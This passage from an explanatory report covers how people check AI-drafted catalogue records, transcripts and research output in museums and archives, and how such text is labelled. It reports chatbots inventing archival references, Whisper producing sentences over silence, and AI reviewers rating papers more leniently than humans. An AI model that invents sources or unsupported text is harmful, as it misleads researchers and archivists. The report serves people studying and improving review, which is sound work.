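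Medical studies have found catch rates near both the highest and the lowest in this table. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study of notes made by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent, a reduction of about 88 per cent. These errors are probably fairly easy to find, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

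PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited a language model's draft replies to 18 messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of these faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

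According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty replies were sent unedited. So in roughly another quarter of cases, the doctor changed something but left the error in. A museum that treats every edited draft as checked could also let errors through.

### Forty archaeological photographs

The closest experiment in an archive is probably *ArchiveGPT* (Abele, Anders and colleagues, 2025), which studied how people judge AI catalogue descriptions. This is related to, but different from, how many errors they catch.

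The Leibniz-Zentrum für Archäologie in Mainz, Germany, keeps photographic prints mounted on cards, with typed or handwritten notes about what they show. Abele and colleagues chose 40 cards showing archaeological objects, buildings, landscapes and people. Specialists in archives and archaeology described each card in a ten-field template. InternVL2, an open-source vision-language model, filled in the same template from an image of each card.

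The experiment used AI descriptions that people had already screened. The model wrote three versions of each description, with different settings for randomness. A non-expert picked the best version, avoiding typos and any errors a non-expert could detect, and an expert then verified the German translation.

Each of the 139 participants judged all 80 descriptions beside the photographs, but could not see the notes on the cards. They rated each description's accuracy and usefulness from 0 to 100 per cent, then said whether AI had written it. Abele and colleagues classed 29 of them as experts and 110 as non-experts. The expert group could include students of archaeology or history and people who research archives as a hobby, so it was probably less experienced than a museum's cataloguing staff.

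Participants were right 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They had expected to score 49 per cent. The study's statistical model estimates that experts recognised 62 per cent of the AI descriptions and non-experts 55 per cent, while both groups recognised about 70 per cent of the expert-written ones. The figure for expert-written descriptions is higher partly because people tended to answer "expert-written" when in doubt.

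To allow for that tendency, Abele and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart. A score of 0 is no better than guessing. Experts averaged 0.83 and non-experts 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

Participants rated the AI descriptions 68 per cent accurate and 58 per cent useful on average, against 76 and 70 per cent for the expert-written ones. The accuracy rating for the expert-written descriptions may have been this low because participants could not see the notes that supported many of the details. Ratings for accuracy and usefulness were more closely correlated among expert participants (0.87) than among non-experts (0.69), perhaps because experts have little use for an inaccurate record.

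Taking part made people slightly less willing to use AI in general (from 5.43 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less trusting of it (from 3.86 to 3.66, also out of seven). Experts were less willing to use it than non-experts both before and after, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

The AI descriptions that participants rated as more accurate and useful were also harder to recognise as AI. A convincing but wrong description might also be hard to recognise, so reviewers can't rely on whether a draft "sounds like AI" to decide if it needs a careful check.

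The finding does not show that people miss more errors in such drafts, because Abele and colleagues did not plant errors or ask anyone to correct the text. Many descriptions presumably got high ratings because they were accurate, but a description with a wrong find spot that nobody noticed would also get a high rating. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. People who took a description for an expert's work may also have rated it more generously.

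We may learn more about missed errors from how the descriptions were prepared than from the ratings. Abele and colleagues report that small misreadings of the cards and hallucinations persisted in the AI text. If some of these were in the final set, they had got past both the person who chose the best version and the expert who verified it.

### Accepting the draft, or starting from it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The doctors who sent faulty replies unedited are a likely example, but some of them may not have known that the replies were wrong. To isolate the bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the machine.

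In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent, the level needed for one kind of DNA test.

In 7 per cent of the 560 AI-assisted answers (about 39), an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 560 answers include many cases in which the AI was right, so the risk of being misled when it is wrong must be higher than 7 per cent. The experts were still more accurate overall with AI than without it, so the study does not support withholding AI drafts from reviewers.

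Reviewers can also resist a suggestion and still end up too close to it. This is anchoring, and researchers measure it by how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. Suppose a cataloguer would date a photograph to 1900, the AI draft has 1920, and the cataloguer settles on 1910. The cataloguer has moved 10 years out of a possible 20, so w is 0.5. If the photograph is from 1900, the catalogue now has a wrong date that neither the cataloguer nor the model would have chosen alone.

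In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors judging cancer risk with AI moved about 54 per cent. Moving towards advice is sensible when the advice is good, but a reviewer often can't tell whether the date in a draft comes from the old record or is the model's guess.

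These results probably apply best to catalogue fields that require an estimate, such as the date of an undated photograph or the size of a crowd. They apply less to a maker's name stamped on a tool, which a reviewer can check by looking. In one respect, catalogue reviewers may be more exposed to anchoring than the pathologists were, because they usually read the draft before forming their own opinion.

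### Good prose and missing facts

Reviewers may miss errors in fluent prose because they read it faster than clumsy prose. The evidence is indirect. Most of the doctors in Biro's experiment trusted drafts whose errors they had missed, and in the Mainz experiment, the AI descriptions that people rated highly were more likely to be mistaken for expert work. Neither experiment varied the style while keeping the errors the same, so they can't show how much style mattered. A museum could run a simple test by planting the same wrong date in a polished draft and a rough one.

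Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is nothing on the page to correct. Simulation studies cited in *For the record* found this in clinical notes. A reviewer can compare every sentence of a draft with the source, find each one correct, and still miss that the draft omits something important, such as Nixon's name in the poster description at American University.

Omissions are probably harder to catch in a museum than in a clinic. A doctor reviewing an appointment note was in the room and may remember that the patient mentioned a fall, but someone checking a description of a photograph may never have seen the photograph before. A list of questions to answer for each image, such as whether it contains writing and whether the old record names anyone, would at least make the reviewer look for specific things.

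### Knowledge and time

In the pathology experiment, people with more professional experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. People who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more. A reviewer who feels sure about a record after reading the AI's draft may therefore have got some of that confidence from the draft.

Reviewing could also weaken the knowledge it depends on. In *Striking the right balance*, a post on the OCLC blog Hanging Together, experienced cataloguers wondered whether spending more time reviewing records than creating them would make them worse at finding subtle errors. New cataloguers traditionally learn by writing brief records, which are among the easiest to hand over to AI. *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop*, an opinion piece on cataloguing, predicts that reviewers will eventually give most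 records a "nodding approval". These concerns are not based on measurements, but they fit the evidence that experience protects against over-reliance.

The pathologists had a time limit for half of the images. Under the limit, they abandoned correct answers for wrong AI estimates no more often, but the resulting errors were larger. They also relied more on the AI. In a catalogue, the same pattern would mean about as many wrong dates, but the dates would be further off. Earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results, and some found that people in a hurry relied on automation less.

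### The Denver and British Museum pictures

A picture can be a poor choice even if a reviewer finds no factual error in it. The Denver Art Museum displays a late-1800s ornamental collar from Tibet. The collar's label included a ChatGPT picture of a Buddhist statue, a caption saying the collar may have decorated such a statue, and a note that AI had generated the image. According to Westword's *The Denver Art Museum Displayed an AI-Generated Label, Then Took It Down*, the museum removed the picture after visitors complained.

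Staff had looked for a real Tibetan example that they could legally use and found none. Many of the available photographs showed people from China or other Asian countries wearing similar collars, and staff did not want to misrepresent Tibetan culture, so they tried AI. But without a reliable Tibetan picture, they had little to check the AI picture against. The picture also had to show one particular arrangement, without the uncertainty that the caption could express with "may have been used".

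The museum's spokesperson, Andy Sinclair, called the label a one-time internal experiment. Neither she nor Westword identified the person who approved it. The museum now has a committee to guide decisions about AI, with members from its curatorial, education, ethics and other teams.

The British Museum's mistake was easier to avoid. On 27 January 2026 it posted four pictures on Instagram and Facebook of a young woman looking at its exhibits. The woman was AI-generated, and the post tagged both her account and an AI marketing agency. The Gaudie's *The British Museum’s New Controversial Chapter* reports that the museum took the post down after about six hours of criticism.

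The pictures themselves gave reasons for doubt. In one, the woman appears to be looking at the wall instead of the ancient relief on it, according to PetaPixel's *British Museum Deletes AI-Generated Pictures After Backlash*. Cultureel Persbureau's *De AI illusie van het British Museum* (2026) describes her wearing East Asian clothes in one picture and Mexican-looking patterns in another, where she stands before an Aztec object. Critics objected that this treated different cultures as interchangeable.

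In *I can’t ignore the irony of the British Museum’s AI scandal*, Fear asks, "How did this get approved?" The museum did not answer that question or name anyone in its public statements. It said that the pictures were "user-generated" and that it does not post AI-created images. The post carried the hashtag #YourMuseum, which the museum uses for material from the public. Most likely, staff handled the pictures as visitors' photographs, so no check for AI content applied. The museum said it was writing institution-wide AI guidelines, which will need to cover material from outside as well as what its own staff generate.

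In both cases, the public knows which institution was responsible but not which person. Recording who approves each item would not have improved either picture, but it would let staff ask that person how the decision was made.

### Which remedies are likely to help

Putting the source beside the draft is a first step, but it isn't enough for difficult judgements. The AI estimate influenced the pathologists even though they had the tissue image on screen and could zoom in. Seeing the source should help more with facts that a reviewer can read directly, such as an inscription, provided the museum shows the right source. The participants in the Mainz experiment had the photograph but not the notes on the card, so they could not have checked a find spot.

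Reviewers could write down their own estimate of a date or place before opening the draft. They would then notice a disagreement instead of shifting towards the model's answer. The pathology results give this some indirect support, because people who were confident in their own first estimates relied less on the AI. However, the experiment did not test writing down an estimate first as a remedy.

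Software can also highlight the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (2025) tested this with professional translators correcting machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The highlights led to clear improvements on critical errors. Yet most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting. A museum that tries highlighting should therefore measure the errors that remain as well as asking reviewers whether they like it. It should also check the words that were not highlighted, since reviewers could pay less attention to them than they would without highlighting.

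Planted errors are useful mainly for measuring which kinds of error reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of wrong names but only 40 per cent of omissions, the museum knows to revise its instructions on omissions. Reviewers might also stay more alert if they know the queue contains planted errors, but the two studies of planted errors in scientific papers can't show whether they do, because both tested AI reviewers.

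A second human reviewer helps less than it might seem, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer independently caught 90 per cent of faulty drafts, together they would miss only 1 per cent, and the 1,360 wrong records left among Cleveland's 68,000 after one review would fall to 136. But suppose half of the errors are easy and both reviewers catch them all, while the other half are hard and each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent. Each still catches 90 per cent overall, but the pair leaves 272 wrong records instead of 136. A second review doesn't help with errors that neither reviewer has the knowledge to spot.

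A second reviewer should know different things from the first, and should check the draft without knowing whether the first approved it. Checking every draft twice would roughly double the work of review, so most museums would do better to reserve the second check for names, dates and sensitive material.

A second model is much cheaper, but the evidence for it is weak. The AI review systems in *Beyond Imitation* were relatively poor at finding even the planted contradictions. A model may also be too easy on AI text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred AI-written research papers to human-written ones across several models. When people judged the 15 pairs in which the scores differed most, they chose the human-written paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the AI-written one 33.3 per cent.

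*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not favour papers written with AI help over other papers, but rated both kinds substantially higher than human reviewers did. Such leniency would be as unhelpful as favouritism in a catalogue. Judging the merit of a research paper is very different from checking whether a photograph shows a dog or a lamb, so a museum should plant its own errors and test whether a second model catches them before relying on that model.

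Automatic checks are more dependable when they have a fixed list to check against. *Better Recommendations* (2025) proposes validating AI subject terms through the Library of Congress's online data service, an idea similar to Chan's. A cataloguer still has to decide whether each term fits the book.

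## How do historians check AI output before publishing?

A historian who uses AI for research may be the only person who ever compares its output with the sources, because editors and referees rarely consult the same archival material. The check depends on the task. A transcript has to match the page or recording. When a model has classified or summarised thousands of documents, the historian can't reread them all, so he or she reads a sample and looks for anything odd in the totals. If a chatbot suggests a source, the historian has to find and read it, because it may not exist.

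### Scoring a transcript

To score a transcript, researchers compare it with one that a person has carefully made from the same page. They count the fewest single-character changes that would turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the correct text. The result is the character error rate, or CER:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong characters, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words instead of characters.

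Suppose a deed contains the line "Mary Hart sold 12 acres to John Ward", which has eight words and 36 characters, counting spaces. Two programs transcribe it:

| Transcript | Wrong characters | CER | Wrong words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Hart s0ld 12 acrcs to Jchn Ward | 3 | 8.3% | 3 | 37.5% |
| Mary Hart sold 72 acres to John Ward | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 12.5% |

The second transcript scores three times better, but it would mislead a historian because it records Mary Hart selling six times as much land as she did, and a reader could not spot the error from the transcript alone. Anyone can correct the first transcript without seeing the deed.

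Older optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns scanned pages into text, often produced obvious gibberish. The British Library's *blplaybills org better search results using LLMs* quotes old text from a theatre playbill, including "SO MEDAKIDCE" and "Torse Chach". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced nearly perfect text, even from very poor scans. This greatly improves search, but readers no longer have gibberish to warn them that the text may be wrong. Older software could also misread 12 as 72, but readers could often tell from garbled words nearby that the scan was bad.

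### Typed reports from Uruguay

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors of the second kind in transcriptions of the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of over three million pages, mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most pages are typed reports by government agencies. Investigators use archives like this to identify victims of state violence, so a changed name can do real harm. The team tested OCR programs and vision-language models on 175 pages cleared for release. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only models they could run on their own computers.

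Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose model, had the lowest median CER, at 1.72 per cent, compared with 11.86 per cent for Tesseract, a traditional OCR program. Qwen's mean CER was much higher, at 11.17 per cent, because it had very high error rates on a few pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page or began repeating text, often where the page had a long row of dots. DocTR, another traditional program, had a slightly lower mean CER than Qwen, at 10.23 per cent, but its mean WER was about twice as high.

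A historian who tries a model on a few pages could easily miss failures like these. If one page in twenty fails, a random sample of ten pages has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no failures (0.95¹⁰). Software can find most of them by listing the transcripts that are unusually short or repeat the same words.

Changes to the wording are harder to find. The team told the models to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text. Qwen still corrected the misspelling "avejas" to *abejas* (Spanish for "bees") but left "permamentes" unchanged. Surya, a specialised model, kept more of the original spelling but often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones. Some models also added text or replaced a word with one that fitted the sentence but meant something else.

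Such changes barely affect the score. On a page of 2,000 characters, changing "Rosa" to "Rita" adds only 0.1 percentage points to the CER, but the report then names a different woman. Gardella and colleagues point out that names and dates are more prone to these errors because they are harder to infer from the surrounding words. A historian with limited time should therefore check names, dates and numbers against the image first.

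How much a corrected spelling matters depends on what the transcript is for. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) acknowledges that historical documents are primary sources whose text people should preserve. Its scoring nevertheless favours correct language over a fully diplomatic transcription, one that reproduces the page exactly, because the competition is mainly concerned with search. Corrected spelling helps someone searching for bees, but it would mislead someone studying how well the dictatorship's clerks could write, because the spelling in the transcript would be Qwen's.

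Language models can also correct OCR text. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) tested this on scanned historical newspapers in old typefaces. The best combinations reached a character error rate of 1.53 per cent and a word error rate of 4.93 per cent. But a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, raised the character error rate of Apple's OCR from 3.66 to 4.80 per cent, because such models tend to add words instead of correcting the existing ones. Even at a word error rate of 4.93 per cent, a 200-word quotation would contain about ten wrong words, so a historian still has to check every quotation against the page.

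### Handwriting

These rates are for typed and printed pages. *WildHandBench* (2026) tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents, including tables and formulas as well as ordinary text, and found handwriting substantially harder for current models than print. It also measures how many errors come from a model predicting likely wording instead of transcribing the marks on the page. A historian would want to know this about any model, because text with these errors still reads well.

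The error rate for one family's letters depends on the writers, the ink and the scans, so a general benchmark can't provide it. The historian can measure it by transcribing several pages by hand and comparing them with the model's version. The pages should include different writers and some of the worst scans. It is best to finish the hand transcription before looking at the model's, because seeing the model's suggestion for a doubtful word makes it harder to read that word independently.

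### Interviews in several languages

For *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026), Wong, Wong She and colleagues interviewed five elders in New Zealand who speak English and Cantonese or a related variety, such as Taishanese. They transcribed the interviews with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. To test it, they first transcribed by hand a passage of 9 minutes and 33 seconds in which one man moves between English, te reo Māori and Chinese languages.

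The word error rate ranged from 12.1 to 40.65 per cent, depending on the version of Whisper and its settings. The best version had the lowest rate when it detected the language itself, but its rate was 30.05 per cent when the team set it to English. Testing the settings on a short passage is therefore worthwhile before transcribing a whole collection. Even the best result amounts to about 145 errors in less than ten minutes of speech.

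Many of the worst errors came where the speaker switched from English to another language. When he says "go to hell" in two Chinese varieties, two versions of Whisper wrote "New Zealand or New Zealand". His mother is from Hong Kong, and in another passage he compares his parents' words for everyday things. He gives two different words for "bowl", but Whisper wrote "Wan" for both and turned "bowl" into "bull", so the transcript lost the difference he was explaining. It also transcribed a Taishanese "thank you" as "or Dear".

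The project shows that AI can save a lot of time, although its estimate of the savings is generous. Whisper took five hours to process 12 hours and 42 minutes of recordings. Wong and colleagues estimate that transcribing them by hand would take 508 hours, assuming 40 hours of work per hour of speech, the upper figure from a survey of linguists who make word-level transcripts. The five hours also exclude checking. Listening to everything once would take another 12 hours and 42 minutes, and correcting the text would take longer still. Wong and colleagues recommend using Whisper for a first draft of the English passages and having people spend their time on the other passages.

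*Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that Whisper had a word error rate of 9.5 per cent on English recordings from a University of Pennsylvania poetry archive. Added words accounted for only 1.3 percentage points of that. The researchers had turned on a setting meant to reduce invented text during silence, and they call Whisper attractive "only if hallucinations are avoided".

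### Words that nobody said

Whisper can produce fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of the problem. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcriptions, and about 38 per cent of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses. In 2025, Barański and colleagues gave Whisper audio without speech, and it produced text for 40.3 per cent of the clips. Much of this text was stock material, such as repeated acknowledgements and phrases from subtitles.

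Pauses are common in oral history, especially when people talk about something painful. If transcription software invents a sentence during a pause, the transcript attributes words to someone who had chosen to stop talking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that a plausible sentence over silence is worse than an error message, because no later step in the process can distinguish it from speech. The usual score, word error rate, can't be calculated for a silent clip because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero.

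Software can list the silent stretches of a recording for the historian to check by ear. The beginning and end of the tape, any music and any change of language also belong on the list. New Zealand's oral historians have traditionally relied more on a time-coded summary than on a full transcript, and they treat the recording as the primary source. Time codes make checking much faster because a historian can go straight to a sentence they want to quote and listen to it.

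### Seaside posters in the wrong places

A historian can check a single quotation against a recording, but can't check ten thousand classifications against their source documents. Research on railway posters at Britain's Science Museum Group is an example of what can go wrong. Many of the posters advertise a destination, but the catalogue often names it only in the free-text description, which makes it hard to use as data. According to MuseumNext's *Turning Collections Into Data*, staff used Google's Gemini to extract the destinations from the descriptions, then matched them to a cleaned list of places and drew a map.

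Setareh Bonyadi, a science communication specialist, describes in a Persian-language commentary what happened when researchers asked an AI tool to map posters that advertised the seaside. They would have expected a line of dots around the coast, but the map showed dense clusters in industrial towns far inland and a few dots in the middle of the North Sea. The tool had mixed up the places where the posters hung with the places they advertised. Curators corrected the map by going back to the data and separating the two kinds of place.

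Bonyadi's account is second-hand and may be wrong in places. She says the posters are in the archive of the *Daily Herald* newspaper, while MuseumNext connects them with the National Railway Museum and does not mention misplaced dots. Her explanation also covers only the inland clusters, because posters could not have hung in the North Sea. The dots there may have had another cause, such as wrong coordinates.

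Assigning a seaside poster to an inland town is a believable error, and it would be very hard to spot in a single record. For example, a catalogue entry might describe a poster for Scarborough that hung at Leeds station, and the model might enter "Leeds" as the place. A reviewer who looks for Leeds in the description will find it and approve the record. The mistake becomes obvious only when hundreds of seaside posters are assigned to inland places.

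Even then, somebody has to know what the map should look like. Seaside posters did hang in industrial towns, where many of the customers lived, so a historian who thought the map showed where posters hung might have published the clusters as a finding. Random errors usually blur a pattern, but a model that repeats the same mistake can create a false one. The dots in the sea were useful because nothing about railway advertising could explain them, so they were clearly errors.

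A map also can't reveal errors that fall in a plausible place. If a poster for Whitby hung in Scarborough and the model's output was Scarborough, the dot would still be on the coast. The historian therefore also needs to check a random sample of records against a precise question, such as "Is this the place the poster advertises?"

The sample should include records that the model left out. Suppose the model sorts 10,000 posters and marks 1,000 as seaside posters. If it wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the other 9,000, the map is missing 180 posters, and checking only the 1,000 would not find them. Daniel Belteki, a research fellow who worked on the museum's map, similarly says that when a place is missing from the data, it is "as though the object was never there" for anyone using the map.

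### Matching people across records

Some results are too good to accept without checking a sample. In the scanned part of the *Daily Herald* archive, staff had recorded only about 200 photographs by George Woodbine. Bonyadi reports that the total rose to more than 2,300 after a model read the stamps and notes on the backs of the prints. This could well be right, since the names were already on the prints. But the backs can have several stamps and different people's handwriting. A historian writing about Woodbine would want to read the backs of a hundred or so of the newly attributed prints before using them to describe his career.

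The Science Museum Group also uses language models to decide whether two records refer to the same person, such as whether an optician called William Harris was also the William Harris who made mathematical instruments. According to MuseumNext, the group's collections data manager, Lawrence Brooks, sees an advantage in having the model's reasoning on record, because a person might make the same decision without writing down why. Written reasons make the match easier to check, but they can sound convincing even when the match is wrong, so the reviewer has to look up the addresses and dates in them.

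At the Smithsonian, trained historians review the data in Revolution Crossroads, a project that uses AI to connect people and objects across several collections. The project covers about 10,000 objects related to people who lived between 1770 and 1810. Boston 25 News' *How the Smithsonian is using AI to connect artifacts* describes one link, to a silversmith who advertised a creamer in a newspaper around 1774. The creamer was similar to one in the National Museum of American History, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the same creamer, a distinction that could easily be lost in a careless summary.

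Becky Kobberod, the Smithsonian's chief digital and innovation officer, says the historians might, for example, recognise a name as somebody's nickname, or realise that what looks like a name is a general term. A reviewer who didn't know the period would probably miss both, even when checking against the document.

### References to documents that do not exist

Chatbots sometimes recommend sources that have never existed. Researchers have been asking the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which are among the most heavily used in the world, for records that AI made up. The ICRC's *Important notice*, from about December 2025, warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International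 Humanitarian Digital Repository. heise online's *AI* calls the ICRC the latest in a growing list of institutions to discuss the problem publicly.

Han found that newer models often wrote "N/A" when a catalogue field had no answer, so the ICRC goes a little too far in saying that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. But a historian can't rely on a model to indicate when information is missing, and an invented reference looks much like a real one.

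The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these emails contain invented citations, although the figure is sometimes taken as the share of requests that are for imaginary documents. The estimate covers one library, and staff may not recognise every email that a chatbot wrote.

Sarah Falls, who runs researcher engagement at the library, told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A librarian can look for a published book in many other libraries' catalogues, but a letter may exist in only one copy, in a box whose finding aid doesn't list it. Its absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist. An archivist may have to open the box to be sure, and the researcher may still suspect that the archive is hiding something. The ICRC has said that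 a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information.

Researchers can do most of this checking before they write to an archive. The ICRC recommends starting with its online catalogue, or with published scholarship that cites its records accurately. If the reference isn't there, researchers may need to trace its administrative history themselves to see whether it belongs to a genuine source, though the ICRC's staff can guide them. A failed search does not prove that AI invented the reference, because the reference may be incomplete or the document may belong to another institution.

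The Library of Virginia plans to have researchers vet their sources first and disclose when a reference came from AI. It will probably also limit the time staff spend on verification. Disclosure helps because an archivist who knows that a chatbot supplied a reference can question whether the document exists before spending hours searching for it in case it was misfiled. The ICRC does not ask for disclosure in its notice.

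Search tools that retrieve documents from an archive avoid some of this trouble. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* describes one that answers questions from the newspapers it finds, so the historian can open the page behind an answer. The historian still has to read that page, because it may not support the answer. If the OCR has misread a name, the search may miss the right page, so an empty result is weak evidence that the newspapers never mentioned the person.

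## How is AI-written text labelled, and what does the law require?

The Library of Virginia wants researchers to disclose when a chatbot gave them a reference. Readers could ask for the same disclosure from an archive that publishes AI text. Some archives and libraries already add an AI label, a notice that a model wrote all or part of a text. Ideally, the label would show which fields the model wrote, which model it was and when, whether a person checked the result, and where to report a mistake. None of the labels compared here includes all of this.

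### Five labels compared

The US National Archives' *Attribution Type*, a page in its guide to catalogue data, describes an "AI / Machine Generated" label for tags, transcriptions, translations, place names and occupations. The label is attached to individual contributions. In the catalogue entry for Aaron Burr's Revolutionary War pension file, for example, it marks five tags, including "Divorce" and "Continental Army", so readers can tell them apart from the archivists' own description.

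A second attribution can name an outside partner. James gives the standard text for one group of transcripts as "Contributed by FamilySearch NARA Partner AI / Machine-Generated". Readers can see who supplied the transcript, but not which model wrote it or when. Volunteers check some of the agency's AI metadata, but the guide has no separate wording for checked output.

American University labels AI metadata in its catalogue records using two fields. According to Davis and colleagues, one contains a term from an internal list for the type of AI metadata in the record. The other contains a warning that the record "may not be 100% accurate" and refers readers to the library's policy. The library uses the policy to name Seeklight, list the thirteen fields that AI may fill, describe how staff review the drafts and give an email address for corrections. Readers who skip the policy see only the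 warning and could easily conclude that nobody had checked the record, although any catalogue record may contain errors.

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales uses the shortest label. McCarthy (2026), who manages its digital archive, writes that staff add "(AI generated description)" to the end of the description field. The model also suggests names, dates and subjects, which the label does not cover. To save money, the archive often sends the model only the first and last five or six pages of a long document. The description of a 200-page report may therefore be based on a dozen pages. Many readers would find that more useful to know than the fact that AI wrote the description.

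OCLC's *Special Cataloging Guidelines* cover WorldCat, a catalogue shared by libraries around the world. A note that AI generated all or part of a record goes in field 588 of MARC, the numbered format WorldCat uses, with other notes on where the description came from. One sample note reads "Record generated by AI on May 21, 2024", and another covers only the contents note. If nobody has reviewed a wholly AI-generated record with the item in hand, the cataloguer also gives it level 5, the code for a preliminary record.

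Ex Libris, the company behind the library system Alma, marks each field that AI has enriched with an extra code, according to its *AI Bibliographic Records Enrichment*. A general note also states that AI worked from the text of the resource.

| Label | What AI wrote | Tool or model | Date | Whether a person checked | Where to report errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Archives | The labelled tag, transcript or other contribution | No | No | No | No |
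| American University | A general type | In the policy | No | In the policy | In the policy |
| Institute of Chartered Accountants | The description | No | No | No | No |
| WorldCat | The whole record, a named part or "some metadata" | No | Yes | Implied, as the note is for unreviewed text | No |
| Ex Libris | Each marked field | No | No | No | No |

Staff need to know the model and date more than readers do. A museum that discovers the model it used in March misread inscriptions can find the affected records only if it recorded both for each description. Most readers would need to know only that a model drafted the description, that an archivist checked it against the photograph, and where to send corrections.

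### Where a label is stored, and how it gets lost

The quickest way to label a collection is to add a line to the website's template, so that it appears on every page. But downloaded records don't include the line.

An AI label stored in a field of the record, as at American University, can travel with the record if the receiving system has a place for it. Many systems exchange records in Dublin Core, a basic format with fifteen standard fields, none of them specifically for AI labels. An aggregator that collects only those fields will lose the label unless someone has copied it into one of them.

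The accountants' tag avoids this problem because it is part of the description. But it comes at the end, so a search page that shows only the first few lines will cut it off. Staff who rewrite the description can also delete the tag by accident.

An AI label can be hard to find even when it is still in the record. OCLC does not index field 588, so a cataloguer can't search WorldCat for all the records with an AI note in that field. Alma doesn't index it either, so Ex Libris temporarily adds a number with the prefix "(Exl-AI)" to another field of the records it enriches.

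Harvard's *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT*, guidance for the university's cataloguers, describes labels that are even easier to lose. A new record has an "AI generated" label on the cataloguer's screen, and AI additions to an existing record appear in purple or orange. The label and the colours disappear when the cataloguer saves the record. The field 588 note remains until a cataloguer removes it, and staff can also check earlier versions of the record.

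Harvard has set up the tool to keep new AI records out of WorldCat, the catalogue it shares with other libraries, until a cataloguer has reviewed them. The records do go into HOLLIS, Harvard's own public catalogue, unless staff suppress them, so Harvard's readers may see unreviewed records.

Other libraries may be less careful, and OCLC states that it will not prevent anyone from adding AI-generated metadata to WorldCat. Labelling therefore depends on the library that contributed the record. If that library left out the note, every library that copies the record will treat it as ordinary cataloguing.

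### Labels on edited drafts

American University and the accountants' institute keep the label after a person has edited the draft. But under WorldCat's guidance, a cataloguer who reviews an AI-generated record with the item in hand leaves out the AI note, or may delete it if the record is already in WorldCat.

Deciding whether an AI-generated description needs a label after people have edited it can be difficult, as with the anti-war poster at American University. Reviewers added the names of the caricatured politicians but kept much of Seeklight's wording, including twelve consecutive words about the men's clothes and the map. Counting the changed words would not settle the question, because correcting one date can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

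The best argument for keeping the label is that an edited draft can still contain the model's errors, as some of the doctors' replies to patients did. Staff may also need to find every draft a faulty model wrote, including edited ones.

The label "AI generated description" becomes false if staff have replaced every sentence the model wrote. It can also make a carefully checked record look less reliable than an old one that nobody has checked. Thousands of Puerto Rican radio recordings had wrong titles with no AI label, because people had written them.

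Much of the disagreement comes from using one label for two purposes. In WorldCat, the note mainly shows that a record still needs review, so deleting it afterwards makes sense. At American University, the label shows where the text came from, which review does not change. An institution could record the origin permanently in a staff field and change the public wording to "AI draft, revised by staff" after review. That would be more accurate than keeping the original warning or deleting it.

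Harvard's draft mixes the two purposes. It lets cataloguers leave the AI code on a summary they have verified, but elsewhere treats the same code as a sign that nobody has verified the record. The section on checking AI-generated content is still under review. The wider rules may change too, since OCLC belongs to a task group that is developing principles for AI in cataloguing.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

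Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required some AI labels since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer or run it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. A museum that drafts descriptions with Gemini is a deployer. If it builds its own chatbot, it is also a provider and must make sure visitors know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

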